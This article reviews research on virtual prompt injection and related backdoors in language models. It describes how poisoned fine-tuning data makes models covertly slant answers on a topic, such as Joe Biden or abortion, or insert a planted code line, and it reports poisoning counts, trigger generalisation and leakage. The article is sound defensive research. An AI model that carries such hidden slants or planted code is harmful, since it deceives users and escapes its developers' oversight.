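| Random questions, answers written with the virtual prompt (AutoPoison) | 10.5 | 34.5 | 22.0 |
| On-topic questions, answers written with the virtual prompt (VPI) | 44.5 | 72.0 | 32.0 |

Each topic had 200 test questions, so the results for Biden amount to 21 negative answers with AutoPoison and 89 with VPI. Extra training on the topic can't explain the difference, because training on the on-topic questions with ordinary answers had almost no effect.

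The sum above suggests why the questions matter so much. If a question has nothing to do with Biden, the teacher answers it in nearly the same way with or without the instruction. The two probabilities in the fraction are then almost equal, so the pair adds almost nothing to the sum. Only 7 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples mention Biden, so a random draw of 520 would contain 0.07 of them on average, and AutoPoison's pairs probably included no question about Biden.

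The coding attack shows the same thing more clearly. Alpaca has 131 Python questions, and a random draw would include one or two of them. The AutoPoison model never inserted the planted line, while the model trained on steered Python answers inserted it in 39.6% of its test programs. The training signal comes from the difference between steered and ordinary answers, so only questions where the instruction changes the answer provide it.

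It's less clear why AutoPoison had any effect on answers about Biden, or why it achieved more than half of VPI's increase on abortion. Perhaps the teacher sometimes brought the topic into answers where it didn't belong, and the model learned the tone from those. Yan and colleagues don't investigate this.

### A small share of the data, a large share of the topic

Even at a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the steered pairs outnumber those seven examples. They make up only one in 2,000 training examples but nearly four in five of those about Biden, so the model has seen very little honest material that would contradict them.

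Yan and colleagues kept the steered pairs at 0.5% of the data, about 260 examples, and added ordinary examples about Biden in four steps, up to about 520. Negative answers fell from 44.5% to 29.0%, 21.5%, 14.5% and finally 13.0%. These rates are close to what a model would produce if it reproduced the mixture of answers in its training data. That would give about 22%, half of 44.5%, with equal numbers of steered and ordinary examples, and about 15%, a third of 44.5%, with twice as many ordinary ones. The forward KL favours this kind of compromise when similar questions come with two kinds of answer. The coding attack weakened faster than the mixture would predict, from 29.3% with no ordinary Python examples to 1.2% with about 520.

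The percentage of the dataset that is poisoned may therefore be the wrong measure of the danger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* recounts a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 poisoned documents could install a backdoor in models of any size they tried, and that the number of documents mattered rather than their share of the data. Yan and colleagues used a single dataset size, so in their experiments the number and the share always rose together. A dataset ten times as large would probably also contain more honest material about Biden, which might weaken the effect of the same 520 pairs.

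### Who could plant a virtual prompt

Yan and colleagues consider two outsiders who could poison the training data. The first publishes a dataset and promotes it until a developer adopts it. This person controls every example in the dataset, but not what the developer mixes it with. The second works as an annotator and controls only the answers they write, so their influence depends partly on how many on-topic questions they are given. Shu and colleagues point out that volunteers can join some annotation projects anonymously.

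Neither outsider needs access to the model. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) groups VPI with attacks that require full access to the training data and influence over the training process. That overstates the requirement, since a few dozen added pairs were enough. Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo needed a similarly small number of examples, as few as 90, for a different backdoor that long inputs activate, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026).

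Suppliers of raw web text are a less likely source of this kind of poisoning. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for several small models and then trained them as command-line agents on clean data. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, still ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. But Zhang planted a command rather than a slant on a topic, and 0.1% of a pretraining corpus is far more text than 52 short answers.

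Someone who shares a finished model or adapter controls its weights, and the recipient may never see the training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as separate dangers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people download LoRA adapters without any formal review. It also describes an experiment in which researchers merged one backdoored adapter with several useful ones, and the merged adapters kept both the useful skill and the backdoor.

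Whole models circulate in much the same way. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues found over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and some have had millions of downloads. Their weights differ from the originals by design, so a difference doesn't show whether the uploader changed anything else.

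An attacker can poison even a closed model if its owner sells fine-tuning as a service. Yan and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train gpt-3.5-turbo to act as if the negative prompt were in its input, and 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model. A company that builds a product on such a model could do the same without access to the weights.

When the model's builder is the attacker, only users are left to find the planted prompt. In the other cases, an honest developer can check the data or train a clean model for comparison, and has good reason to. Das and colleagues assume that users can run a standard benchmark and try to remove a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. A builder has no reason to keep the poisoning rate low, so a defence that works at a 1% rate may be of little use to them. But full control doesn't guarantee success, and Das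 and colleagues had trouble making models more positive about a topic.

It is also harder to say what counts as an attack when the model's own developer does the training. Developers routinely decide how a model should handle a subject and train it accordingly. Shu and colleagues note that a model's owner could use their technique for advertising, and the training pairs might look just like an outsider's. The difference between a virtual prompt and a house style may then depend on whether the developer tells users about it, which no one can determine by examining the weights.

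### Known cases

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no deployed model shown to carry a planted virtual prompt. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the steered answers look ordinary and few people can check. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also seen no attackers using its own related technique, which plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons.

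The nearest public example is BadSeek, an open demonstration from early 2025. Its developer modified the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model, so that the model acts as if its system message contained an extra instruction to include a backdoor for a particular web domain. When the model writes HTML, it adds a malicious tag, as the developer explains in a post that SoylentNews reproduced.

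## How the model learns when to switch the behaviour on

The steered pairs in the attack on Joe Biden are all about Biden, and therefore also about a politician, a Democrat and a famous American. A model that criticised every politician would fit these pairs as well as one that criticised only Biden, so the pairs don't establish which description should switch the behaviour on.

The ordinary examples teach the model not to slant its answers on cooking, grammar and the other topics they cover, because a model that criticised everything would give a low probability to most of the answers in those examples. But if few of the examples concern other politicians, they do little to stop the model from criticising those politicians too.

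A short calculation shows why the risk is greatest close to the chosen topic. One training step on the pair $(t_i, r_i)$ moves the weights in the direction that makes the answer $r_i$ more likely. If the step has size $\eta$, the log-probability of an answer $r$ to some other question $x$ changes by about

$$\Delta \ln P_\theta(r \mid x) \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(r \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(r_i \mid t_i)$$

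Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how much every weight affects an answer. The product of two gradients is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, as critical answers about two politicians probably do. A training step on a steered answer about Biden then also makes a critical answer about Kamala Harris a little more likely, while a step on an even-handed answer about another politician counteracts this. The formula covers only one small step, and the gradients change during training, so it explains why the behaviour can spread to neighbouring topics but doesn't predict how far.

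### Tests just outside the topic

Yan and colleagues used contrast instructions to measure how far the behaviour spread to other topics. For each of the three planted topics, they chose nine others and had ChatGPT write 200 questions about each, of the same general type as the questions about the planted topic. The table gives the percentage of negative answers for some of these topics. The similarity column is explained below.

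| Planted topic | Topic of the questions | Clean model | Poisoned model | Change | Similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Joe Biden | 0.0 | 44.5 | +44.5 | 100.0 |
| | Kamala Harris | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 90.0 |
| | Donald Trump | 35.5 | 36.0 | +0.5 | 89.1 |
| | Isaac Newton | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 77.4 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 6.0 | 72.0 | +66.0 | 100.0 |
| | DeepMind | 6.2 | 11.5 | +5.3 | 86.7 |
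| | SpaceX | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 83.8 |
| | Pfizer | 2.9 | 5.4 | +2.5 | 78.6 |
| Abortion | Abortion | 10.0 | 32.0 | +22.0 | 100.0 |
| | Euthanasia | 7.3 | 10.2 | +2.9 | 87.3 |
| | Capital punishment | 33.0 | 30.5 | −2.5 | 82.7 |

The model showed the behaviour almost entirely on the planted topic. The increase for Harris was three answers in 200, and the increase averaged 0.7 percentage points across all 27 contrast topics.

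Most of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from chance. There is no obvious reason for an attack on abortion to make a model kinder to the death penalty, so the 2.5-point drop there gives a rough idea of the noise. DeepMind's increase is about twice as large, but that is only about 11 answers. OpenAI's neighbours are better evidence of leakage as a group, since seven of the nine rose and none fell. Among Biden's neighbours, four rose and three fell.

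The similarity figures come from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. For two such lists $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

and it equals 1, or 100%, when the lists point in the same direction. Yan and colleagues conclude that more similar topics tend to change slightly more. That fits the calculation above, but the evidence for it is thin. Across OpenAI's nine neighbours the correlation between similarity and increase is 0.81, and without DeepMind it falls to 0.37. Trump is almost as similar to Biden as Harris is, and the answers about him hardly changed.

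The measure is also crude. Isaac Newton and Joe Biden have a similarity of 77%, so most of the scale goes unused. The embedding model is not the one Yan and colleagues poisoned. The formula depends on the poisoned model's own gradients, which may group subjects differently.

The coding attack gave a similar result. The planted line appeared in 39.6% of the Python answers and 3.0% of the Java answers. The Java figure may be too low, because Yan and colleagues searched for the exact text of the Python command. Java programs usually print with "println", so the search would have missed any planted line that the model had translated into Java.

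### Cases nearer the edge

These contrast questions are all about subjects other than the planted one. None of them compares Biden with Trump or mentions Biden only in passing, cases where even a person might be unsure whether the question counts as "discussing Joe Biden".

The behaviour can switch on even when a question doesn't name the topic the model was trained on. *ToxScreen* trained models to be negative about Elon Musk whenever he came up. One model was asked, with no mention of Musk, to explain what a gigafactory is and how Tesla relies on them. It replied that the owner had repeatedly overpromised and that the factories had become symbols of his erratic management. Someone auditing the model for bias against Musk might not think to ask about factories, although a user could easily ask about them.

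Across six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the strongest version of this attack produced negative remarks about Musk in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him. On control questions that didn't mention him, the rate was 0% to 3%. The boundary may be less sharp than it looks, because the judge counted only negativity towards Musk. If a model had also become harsher about Jeff Bezos, the control figure would not have changed. Yan and colleagues' contrast tests are better here because they measure sentiment towards each neighbouring topic.

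A different attack in *ToxScreen* generalised much further beyond its trigger. It made the model comply with harmful requests when a phrase referring to Joe Biden was attached. On Llama 3.1 8B, phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama also triggered this behaviour, in up to 97% of cases. The researchers conclude that the model had learned the broader category of prominent US political figures.

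The training data probably explains much of the difference. In the refusal attack, the ordinary examples included the same harmful requests with no phrase attached. This taught the model to distinguish requests with a politician's name from requests without one, but gave it no reason to distinguish between politicians. The name was also unrelated to the request, whereas in the attack on Biden's reputation it determined what the answer was about. However, part of the apparent spread behind the 97% figure may be a general weakening of the model's refusals, since random tokens had a median success rate of 53% in a refusal attack on the same base model.

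### Conditions with two parts

A trigger scenario can also combine several conditions. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. This trigger depends on both topic and tone, so the model should answer normally if someone asks a calm question about the books or gushes about a different series.

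Triggering examples alone can't teach the model when to switch the behaviour on. Each has both the topic (Harry Potter) and the register (obsessive), and most ordinary examples have neither, so four rules fit the data equally well: react to the topic, to the register, to either, or only to both together. Calm questions about Harry Potter with normal answers rule out "topic" and "either". Obsessive messages about other series, also with normal answers, rule out "register", which leaves only the intended rule of reacting to both together.

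Haselhorst and colleagues call these extra examples near misses, and used about as many of them as triggering examples. The finished model reacted to every triggering message in their test and to none of the others. Early in training it had also reacted to a significant fraction of non-triggering messages, so it seems to have learned a broad rule first and narrowed it later. These results come from a single training run. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report a version without near misses, so it's unclear how much of the precision is due to them.

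If the training data lacks examples of normal behaviour, the model may show the planted behaviour even without the trigger. BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark, includes training data that teaches a model to refuse requests when a trigger is present. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that models trained on this data often refused without the trigger as well. In response, the researchers added ordinary answers to harmless requests and ordinary safety refusals of harmful ones. They also attached the trigger to some harmful requests and kept the normal refusal as the answer. Otherwise, the trigger would have replaced the model's usual refusal of those requests with the planted one, making the two hard to tell apart in testing.

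Two-part conditions make a planted behaviour harder to find by asking questions. Another of Haselhorst and colleagues' models favours redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. A tester who asked it hundreds of political questions without claiming such a job would see nothing unusual. Prompts that meet only one part of the condition still leave a trace inside the model, which Haselhorst and colleagues use to detect the behaviour.

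The boundary needn't be sharp either. A third model makes sexist remarks in reply to racist messages, more often the more racist the message is. The definition of VPI has only two cases, inside the trigger scenario and outside it, but a trained model can sometimes act on the virtual prompt for a wide range of inputs in between. In agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the trigger can be the circumstances of a request instead of its subject. The triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) include the user's location, network address, language and register.

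### Rules that go beyond the examples

It is hard to predict which rule a model will learn from its examples, even when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard as the trigger. The model was expected to learn a general pattern, in which any technical authority followed by a section number would work, because this seemed easier for a small adapter to store than one exact string. Tests with 42 different openings, including other standards, other section numbers and changes of spacing or punctuation, showed that the model had learned something narrower.

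*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to misbehave when its input contained a particular instruction about ducks. Reworded versions of the instruction also triggered misaligned answers, so the model had apparently learned to respond to the instruction's meaning. One variation, "it quacks like a duck", produced misaligned answers 23.8% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the wording used in training. Without any such instruction, the rate was close to zero.

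A model can respond to a trigger that isn't in its training data. One trigger in *ToxScreen* was the name "Joe Biden", but the training examples used other phrases for him, including "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In the models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, refusal attacks using either this trigger or a single fixed word succeeded 72% to 82% of the time. The name is an easy test because "Joe" and "Biden" both appear in the training phrases.

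Betley and colleagues describe what they call inductive backdoors, in which the model learns part of the backdoor by generalising. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe one of these and repeat it on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training data paired 2027 dates with Israeli content, and dates from 2024 to 2026 with randomly chosen dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, for example naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency in the world.

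In this case the date does occur in the training data, but the model adds the behaviour itself, because none of the examples concerned intelligence agencies. Someone who checked the data for political bias could easily overlook a list of dates and dishes. In VPI, by contrast, the training answers already show the slant the attacker wants, and the model only has to apply it to new questions about the same topic.

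Mahmoud and colleagues also identified five features, or patterns of internal activity, that helped control several other backdoors, including ones that cause refusals and harmful advice. These had little effect on the 2027 backdoor, which only two features controlled consistently. Both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, which suggests that the model had linked the date to a subject rather than learning a general switch between normal and planted behaviour. They give no figure for how often the biased answers appeared, so it's unclear how strong the backdoor was in their copy.

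### Changes outside the trigger

Training a model to show a behaviour only when a trigger is present can also change the model in other ways. In a July 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (the *ToxScreen* team) compared poisoned models with models fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. Scores on three general benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of the clean models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions, the changes ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points across variants. The test questions didn't contain the trigger, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning also affects the model outside the trigger condition.

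Fine-tuned models differ somewhat from one training run to the next, which could account for part of this range. But according to *ToxScreen*, attacks on refusal lowered the truthfulness score, while attacks that made the model negative raised it. Perhaps a model that has learned to be negative is also more likely to reject a popular belief, though *ToxScreen* didn't test this. An auditor would need a clean model for comparison to notice the change, and would be unlikely to suspect a model because its truthfulness score was higher.

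The planted behaviour seldom appeared without its trigger. Models trained to take a negative tone did so on 1% to 3% of inputs without the trigger. The main exception was compliance with harmful requests, which reached 23% without the trigger in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 45% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These models would probably fail an ordinary safety test before anyone looked for a backdoor. *ToxScreen* typically poisoned 10% of the training examples, far more than Yan and colleagues did, so the side effects it reports may be larger than those of a typical VPI attack.

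Research on personas, the characters that a model adopts, suggests that leakage might be predictable. The researchers behind *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models to show a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared in others. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another, they found roughly

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

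Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. A line fitted without one of the models typically explained 67% of the variation in that model's rates for an unsafe persona and 94% for a sycophantic one. Training only the earlier layers generally made the unsafe persona spread more than training only the later ones.

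The experiment gave these personas no trigger and did not try to confine them, so the formula may not apply to virtual prompts. If it did, stronger attacks would leak more. Yan and colleagues' results only partly fit this prediction. The attack on OpenAI was the strongest and leaked the most, but the attack on Biden had twice the effect of the one on abortion and leaked no more.

Leakage also occurs in commercial models, even without an attacker. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which a quirk from training one persona appeared throughout a deployed model.

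### A student that learns the behaviour without the condition

Developers often train one model on another's answers, so a planted behaviour might pass from teacher to student. A student trained only on answers to off-topic questions gets examples for the second term of the conditional-prompt objective, which covers inputs outside the trigger scenario, but none for the first. If the teacher behaved exactly like a clean model on those questions, its answers would teach the student nothing about the backdoor. If the planted behaviour leaks slightly into those answers, the student can learn what leaks, but it sees no examples that would teach it when to switch the behaviour on.

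In a small experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, two researchers trained a teacher model to talk about owls whenever a message began with "mango". They collected its answers to messages without that word, removed any that mentioned owls or related words, and fine-tuned copies of the original model on the rest. When asked for their favourite animal, these copies said "owl" more often than copies trained on answers from a teacher without the owl behaviour. They did so without the trigger, and "mango" seemed if anything to make the answer less likely. The copies had picked up the behaviour weakly, without the condition that triggered it in the teacher.

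The experiment builds on work by Cloud and colleagues, who found that a model can pick up a teacher's preferences from text that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. But a simpler explanation may be that the filter missed less obvious traces of the backdoor. It removed 3% to 5% of the backdoored teacher's answers and only 1% to 2% of the clean teacher's, and some of the removed answers mentioned owls explicitly, so the backdoor was already affecting the teacher's answers.

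The evidence is also slight, coming from four students, one planted preference and one test question. The rate of "owl" answers varied widely when the researchers replaced "mango" with other words. The researchers suggest that someone who suspects a backdoor could train a student on the model's ordinary answers and look for the behaviour in the student, without having to guess the trigger. It is unknown whether this would work for a slant on a single topic. A student of the Biden model might become slightly more negative about everything, which would be much harder to notice than a preference for owls.

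## How strong the effect is and how close it comes to a real prompt

The natural way to measure a virtual prompt's effect is to compare it with the effect of the same instruction written into the input. Yan and colleagues made this comparison for every behaviour they planted, and the virtual prompt had the larger effect each time. Their experiments date from 2023 and used models far behind today's best, so some of the results may not hold for newer models.

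### The 2023 results

The main tests used Alpaca 7B with a poisoning rate of 1%. Each poisoned model learned one behaviour: a slant for or against one of three topics, the "pwned!" line in Python code, or step-by-step reasoning on maths problems. To measure a slant, the researchers had ChatGPT label the answers to 200 test questions as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. For code, they searched the answers to 164 Python problems for the planted line. For maths, they counted correct answers to 1,319 school word problems.

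They also tested clean Alpaca and the teacher, text-davinci-003, with and without the instruction added to the input (explicit injection). All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, written prompt | Alpaca, virtual prompt | Teacher | Teacher, written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative on Joe Biden | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.5 | 0.5 | 44.0 |
| Negative on OpenAI | 6.0 | 21.0 | 72.0 | 4.5 | 76.5 |
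| Negative on abortion | 10.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Positive on Joe Biden | 82.5 | 90.5 | 93.0 | 86.5 | 98.0 |
| Positive on OpenAI | 82.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 | 91.5 | 97.5 |
| Positive on abortion | 35.5 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Planted line in Python answers | 0.0 | 6.1 | 39.6 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| Maths problems solved | 5.5 | 8.6 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 57.9 |

With 200 answers, a rate near 40% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. On abortion, the written prompt produced 51 negative answers from clean Alpaca and the virtual prompt produced 64, which is a small enough difference to be chance. The gap on Biden, 22 against 89, is too large for that. On Biden and OpenAI, a positive slant could not raise the rate of positive answers much, because clean Alpaca already answered more than 80% of those questions positively.

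Yan and colleagues give one figure per setting, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. They may vary somewhat, since a second unpoisoned model, whose training data included additional ordinary examples about OpenAI, gave 29.5% negative answers with the written prompt, compared with 21.0% for clean Alpaca.

The planted behaviour barely affected the quality of answers to general instructions. GPT-4 rated answers to 218 of these on a scale from 1 to 10, and the model fine-tuned to act as if it had the negative Biden prompt averaged 5.0, against 5.1 for clean Alpaca. On questions about Biden, the average fell from 7.3 to 5.3. With the written prompt, the teacher's average fell by about as much, from 7.8 to 5.7. GPT-4 judged each answer against the original question only, so it seems to have marked answers down for their slant.

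### Which model the prompt would have influenced

Fine-tuning Alpaca 7B to act as if an instruction were in its input works better than actually putting it there. Alpaca 7B is poor at following instructions, so adding a sentence to its input often changes little. The teacher follows instructions much better, and Alpaca learned to imitate the teacher's responses to the prompt without the prompt in its own input.

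The phrase "as if the text were there" is therefore incomplete until one specifies which model would be reading the text. Two ratios, built like Choi and colleagues' score for context distillation, make the difference concrete:

$$R_{\text{own}} = \frac{V - C}{C_p - C}, \qquad R_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{V - C}{T_p - C}$$

Here $V$ is the result for the model with the virtual prompt, and $C$ is the result for the clean model. $C_p$ and $T_p$ are the results for the clean model and the teacher when the prompt is written into their input. A ratio of 1 means that the virtual prompt has the same effect as the written one.

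For negative answers about Biden, $R_{\text{own}}$ is 4.0 and $R_{\text{teacher}}$ is 1.0. For the planted line of code, they are 6.5 and 0.41, so the code attack is either more than six times as strong as a real prompt or less than half as strong, depending on the ratio. Across the three negative slants, $R_{\text{teacher}}$ is between 0.92 and 1.01, so these students came very close to their teacher.

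The virtual prompt's advantage over a written prompt should shrink as models get better at following instructions, because imitating the teacher can't strengthen the response of a model that already follows written instructions as well as the teacher does. The 2023 results give some support for this. The written prompt produced more negative answers from a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca than from the smaller one, while the virtual prompt's effect hardly changed.

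Yan and colleagues found abortion the hardest topic to slant and OpenAI the easiest. The teacher, with the prompt in its input, showed the same order: 76.5% negative on OpenAI, 44.0% on Biden and 34.0% on abortion. The planted answers about abortion were therefore probably less often negative, and the student reproduced that. Yan and colleagues suspect instead that a model's leanings are harder to change on subjects that its pretraining data covers at length. But positive steering on abortion worked well, with a rise of 37.5 points, which doesn't suggest that the model's leanings on that topic are hard to change.

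### A helpful virtual prompt

The maths experiment shows how a developer might use the technique openly. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was then a well-known way to make models reason more accurately. Yan and colleagues used that sentence as the virtual prompt and took the questions from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

The resulting model solved 15.5% of the test problems, nearly three times as many as clean Alpaca. The average length of its answers grew from 18.8 to 69.0, close to the teacher's average of 67.9 with the written prompt, so Alpaca had learned to write out its steps much as the teacher did. But it did not learn to get the steps right as often as the teacher, which solved 57.9% of the problems, so $R_{\text{teacher}}$ is only 0.19.

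Clean Alpaca also wrote longer answers when it had the sentence in its input, with an average length of 54.5, but it solved only 8.6% of the problems. It would be wrong to credit the whole difference to the virtual prompt, because the trained model was also trained on 520 worked solutions to similar problems, which teach methods of solving them as well as the habit of showing the steps. A model trained on the same questions with the teacher's short answers solved 6.1%, so practice on the questions alone doesn't explain the gain. However, no control separates the effect of learning the methods from the effect of learning to show the steps.

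Developers now routinely train models to reason before answering, without anyone having to ask. The experiment is a small early version of that.

### What the percentages count

The teacher, which had the virtual prompt in its input, reached 44.0%, so the poisoned model's 44.5% was about as much as this wording could achieve on these questions. Some of the questions leave no room for criticism, such as which president Biden served under as vice president and what his key achievements are. The virtual prompt also specified only a subtle shift, and only where appropriate.

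The three labels also hide smaller shifts. If an answer about Biden goes from warm to neutral, it has become less favourable, but the share of negative answers stays the same. An average sentiment score would reflect the change. The percentages may therefore understate how much a subtle prompt changes the answers.

ChatGPT's labels could be wrong too, and Yan and colleagues don't report how often they agree with human ones. If ChatGPT is consistently too harsh or too lenient, the error affects every column of the table similarly, so it is fairly safe to compare results within the table, but not with those from a study that uses a different judge.

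Searching for the planted line of code avoids the problem of judgement, but it counts only exact copies of a harmless command. A realistic attacker would want the model to write subtly vulnerable code, which takes many forms and might be harder to plant and to count. The poisoned model solved 12.8% of the Python problems and clean Alpaca solved 9.8%, a difference of five problems. Both models are too weak at programming for the test to show whether the attack damages that ability.

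### How many examples it takes

Yan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.05% to 2%. The results they report for Biden and for Python look like this:

| Steered examples | Poisoning rate | Negative on Biden | Planted line in Python answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 26 | 0.05% | 26% | no clear effect |
| 52 | 0.1% | 40% | no clear effect |
| 260 | 0.5% | 44.5% | 17.1% |
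| 520 | 1% | 44.5% | 39.6% |

For the slant, the first 26 examples add a percentage point each, the next 26 add about half a point each, and examples after the first 260 add nothing. Yan and colleagues say the effect saturates at 1%, but on these figures the model reaches its ceiling, which is again the teacher's own rate, by 0.5%.

The planted line, by contrast, needs about 260 examples to appear at all, and its effect levels off only at around 1,040. Besides the line's varying position and its irrelevance to the request, Yan and colleagues point to a mismatch between training and testing. The training examples used ordinary language to ask for code, while the test problems gave the start of a function for the model to complete.

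The starting probabilities probably matter as well. Language models can already write critically, so a critical slant only needs to make an existing behaviour more common. If a model would use a critical word one time in ten, raising that to 60% means increasing the word's log-probability by $\ln(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.8$ nats. If the model would write `print("pwned!")` at a given point one time in a million, reaching 60% takes an increase of $\ln(0.6/10^{-6}) \approx 13.3$ nats.

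### Count or share

AISLE recounts a finding from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

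The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack succeeded. A third backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples.

All three backdoors have fixed-phrase triggers, and this may be why clean data makes so little difference. Ordinary text never contains the trigger, so however much of it there is, none of it shows the model behaving normally when the trigger is present. Ordinary text about Joe Biden does exactly that for a semantic trigger. The weakening that Yan and colleagues saw when they added such examples roughly follows

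$$\text{rate} \approx q\,\frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of steered examples, $n_c$ the number of ordinary examples on the same topic, and $q$ the rate without competition, here 44.5%. For a fixed phrase $n_c$ is zero in a dataset of any size, so only the count matters. For a topic, $n_c$ grows with the dataset.

A dataset ten times as large as Alpaca's would have about 70 ordinary examples about Biden instead of 7, and the formula then gives 39% for 520 steered examples but only 12% for 26. The larger dataset would greatly weaken the effect of a small number of steered examples but barely change the effect of a large number. This is an extrapolation from one topic, and the formula ignores the minimum number of examples that a model needs to learn a behaviour.

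That minimum depends heavily on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent secretly call a tool. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues also found. But *SilentCall* counts a run as successful only if the backdoor works at least 90% of the time. By that standard, neither the slant on Biden nor the planted line of code would count as a success with any number of poisoned examples, so the difference between 26 examples and 750 partly reflects how success is defined.

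Clean data can even help an attacker. In *SilentCall*, it kept the agent from making the secret call when the trigger was absent. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer in German when a prompt contained the name Michael. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, and training on 100,000 produced at most 4.0%. When clean data was mixed in, German answers peaked at 58.7%, with 30% of the data poisoned. Extra training steps don't explain the increase. A Gemma model showed the same pattern with 30,000 examples, but with 100,000 it could learn the behaviour without clean data. A test that uses only poisoned examples could therefore miss an attack that works in a realistic mixture.

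### Larger models

When Yan and colleagues trained all the weights, increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference to the negative slants but made the planted line of code appear less often. They suggest that the irrelevant line acts as noise in the training data, and that larger models are better at ignoring noise.

The table shows the percentage of negative answers from the clean and poisoned versions of each model in the runs with up to 65 billion parameters, which used LoRA. It also includes two of the earlier results for comparison.

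| Model | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LoRA | 1.5 → 33.0 | 3.0 → 61.0 | 12.5 → 16.0 |
| 13B, LoRA | 1.5 → 35.5 | 4.5 → 56.5 | 14.0 → 16.5 |
| 30B, LoRA | 1.0 → 39.0 | 5.0 → 65.5 | 11.5 → 21.0 |
| 65B, LoRA | 0.5 → 40.5 | 5.5 → 72.5 | 15.5 → 28.0 |
| 7B, all weights | 0.0 → 44.5 | 6.0 → 72.0 | 10.0 → 32.0 |
| Teacher, written prompt | 0.5 → 44.0 | 4.5 → 76.5 | 11.5 → 34.0 |

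Yan and colleagues conclude that larger models suffer more from the attack unless it has already saturated. The LoRA runs support this, but the last two rows qualify it. At 7 billion parameters, the adapter learned the slant less fully than full fine-tuning did, but it had roughly caught up at 65 billion. None of the models was much more slanted than the teacher, so size seems to have helped them copy the planted answers more faithfully, up to the limit set by those answers.

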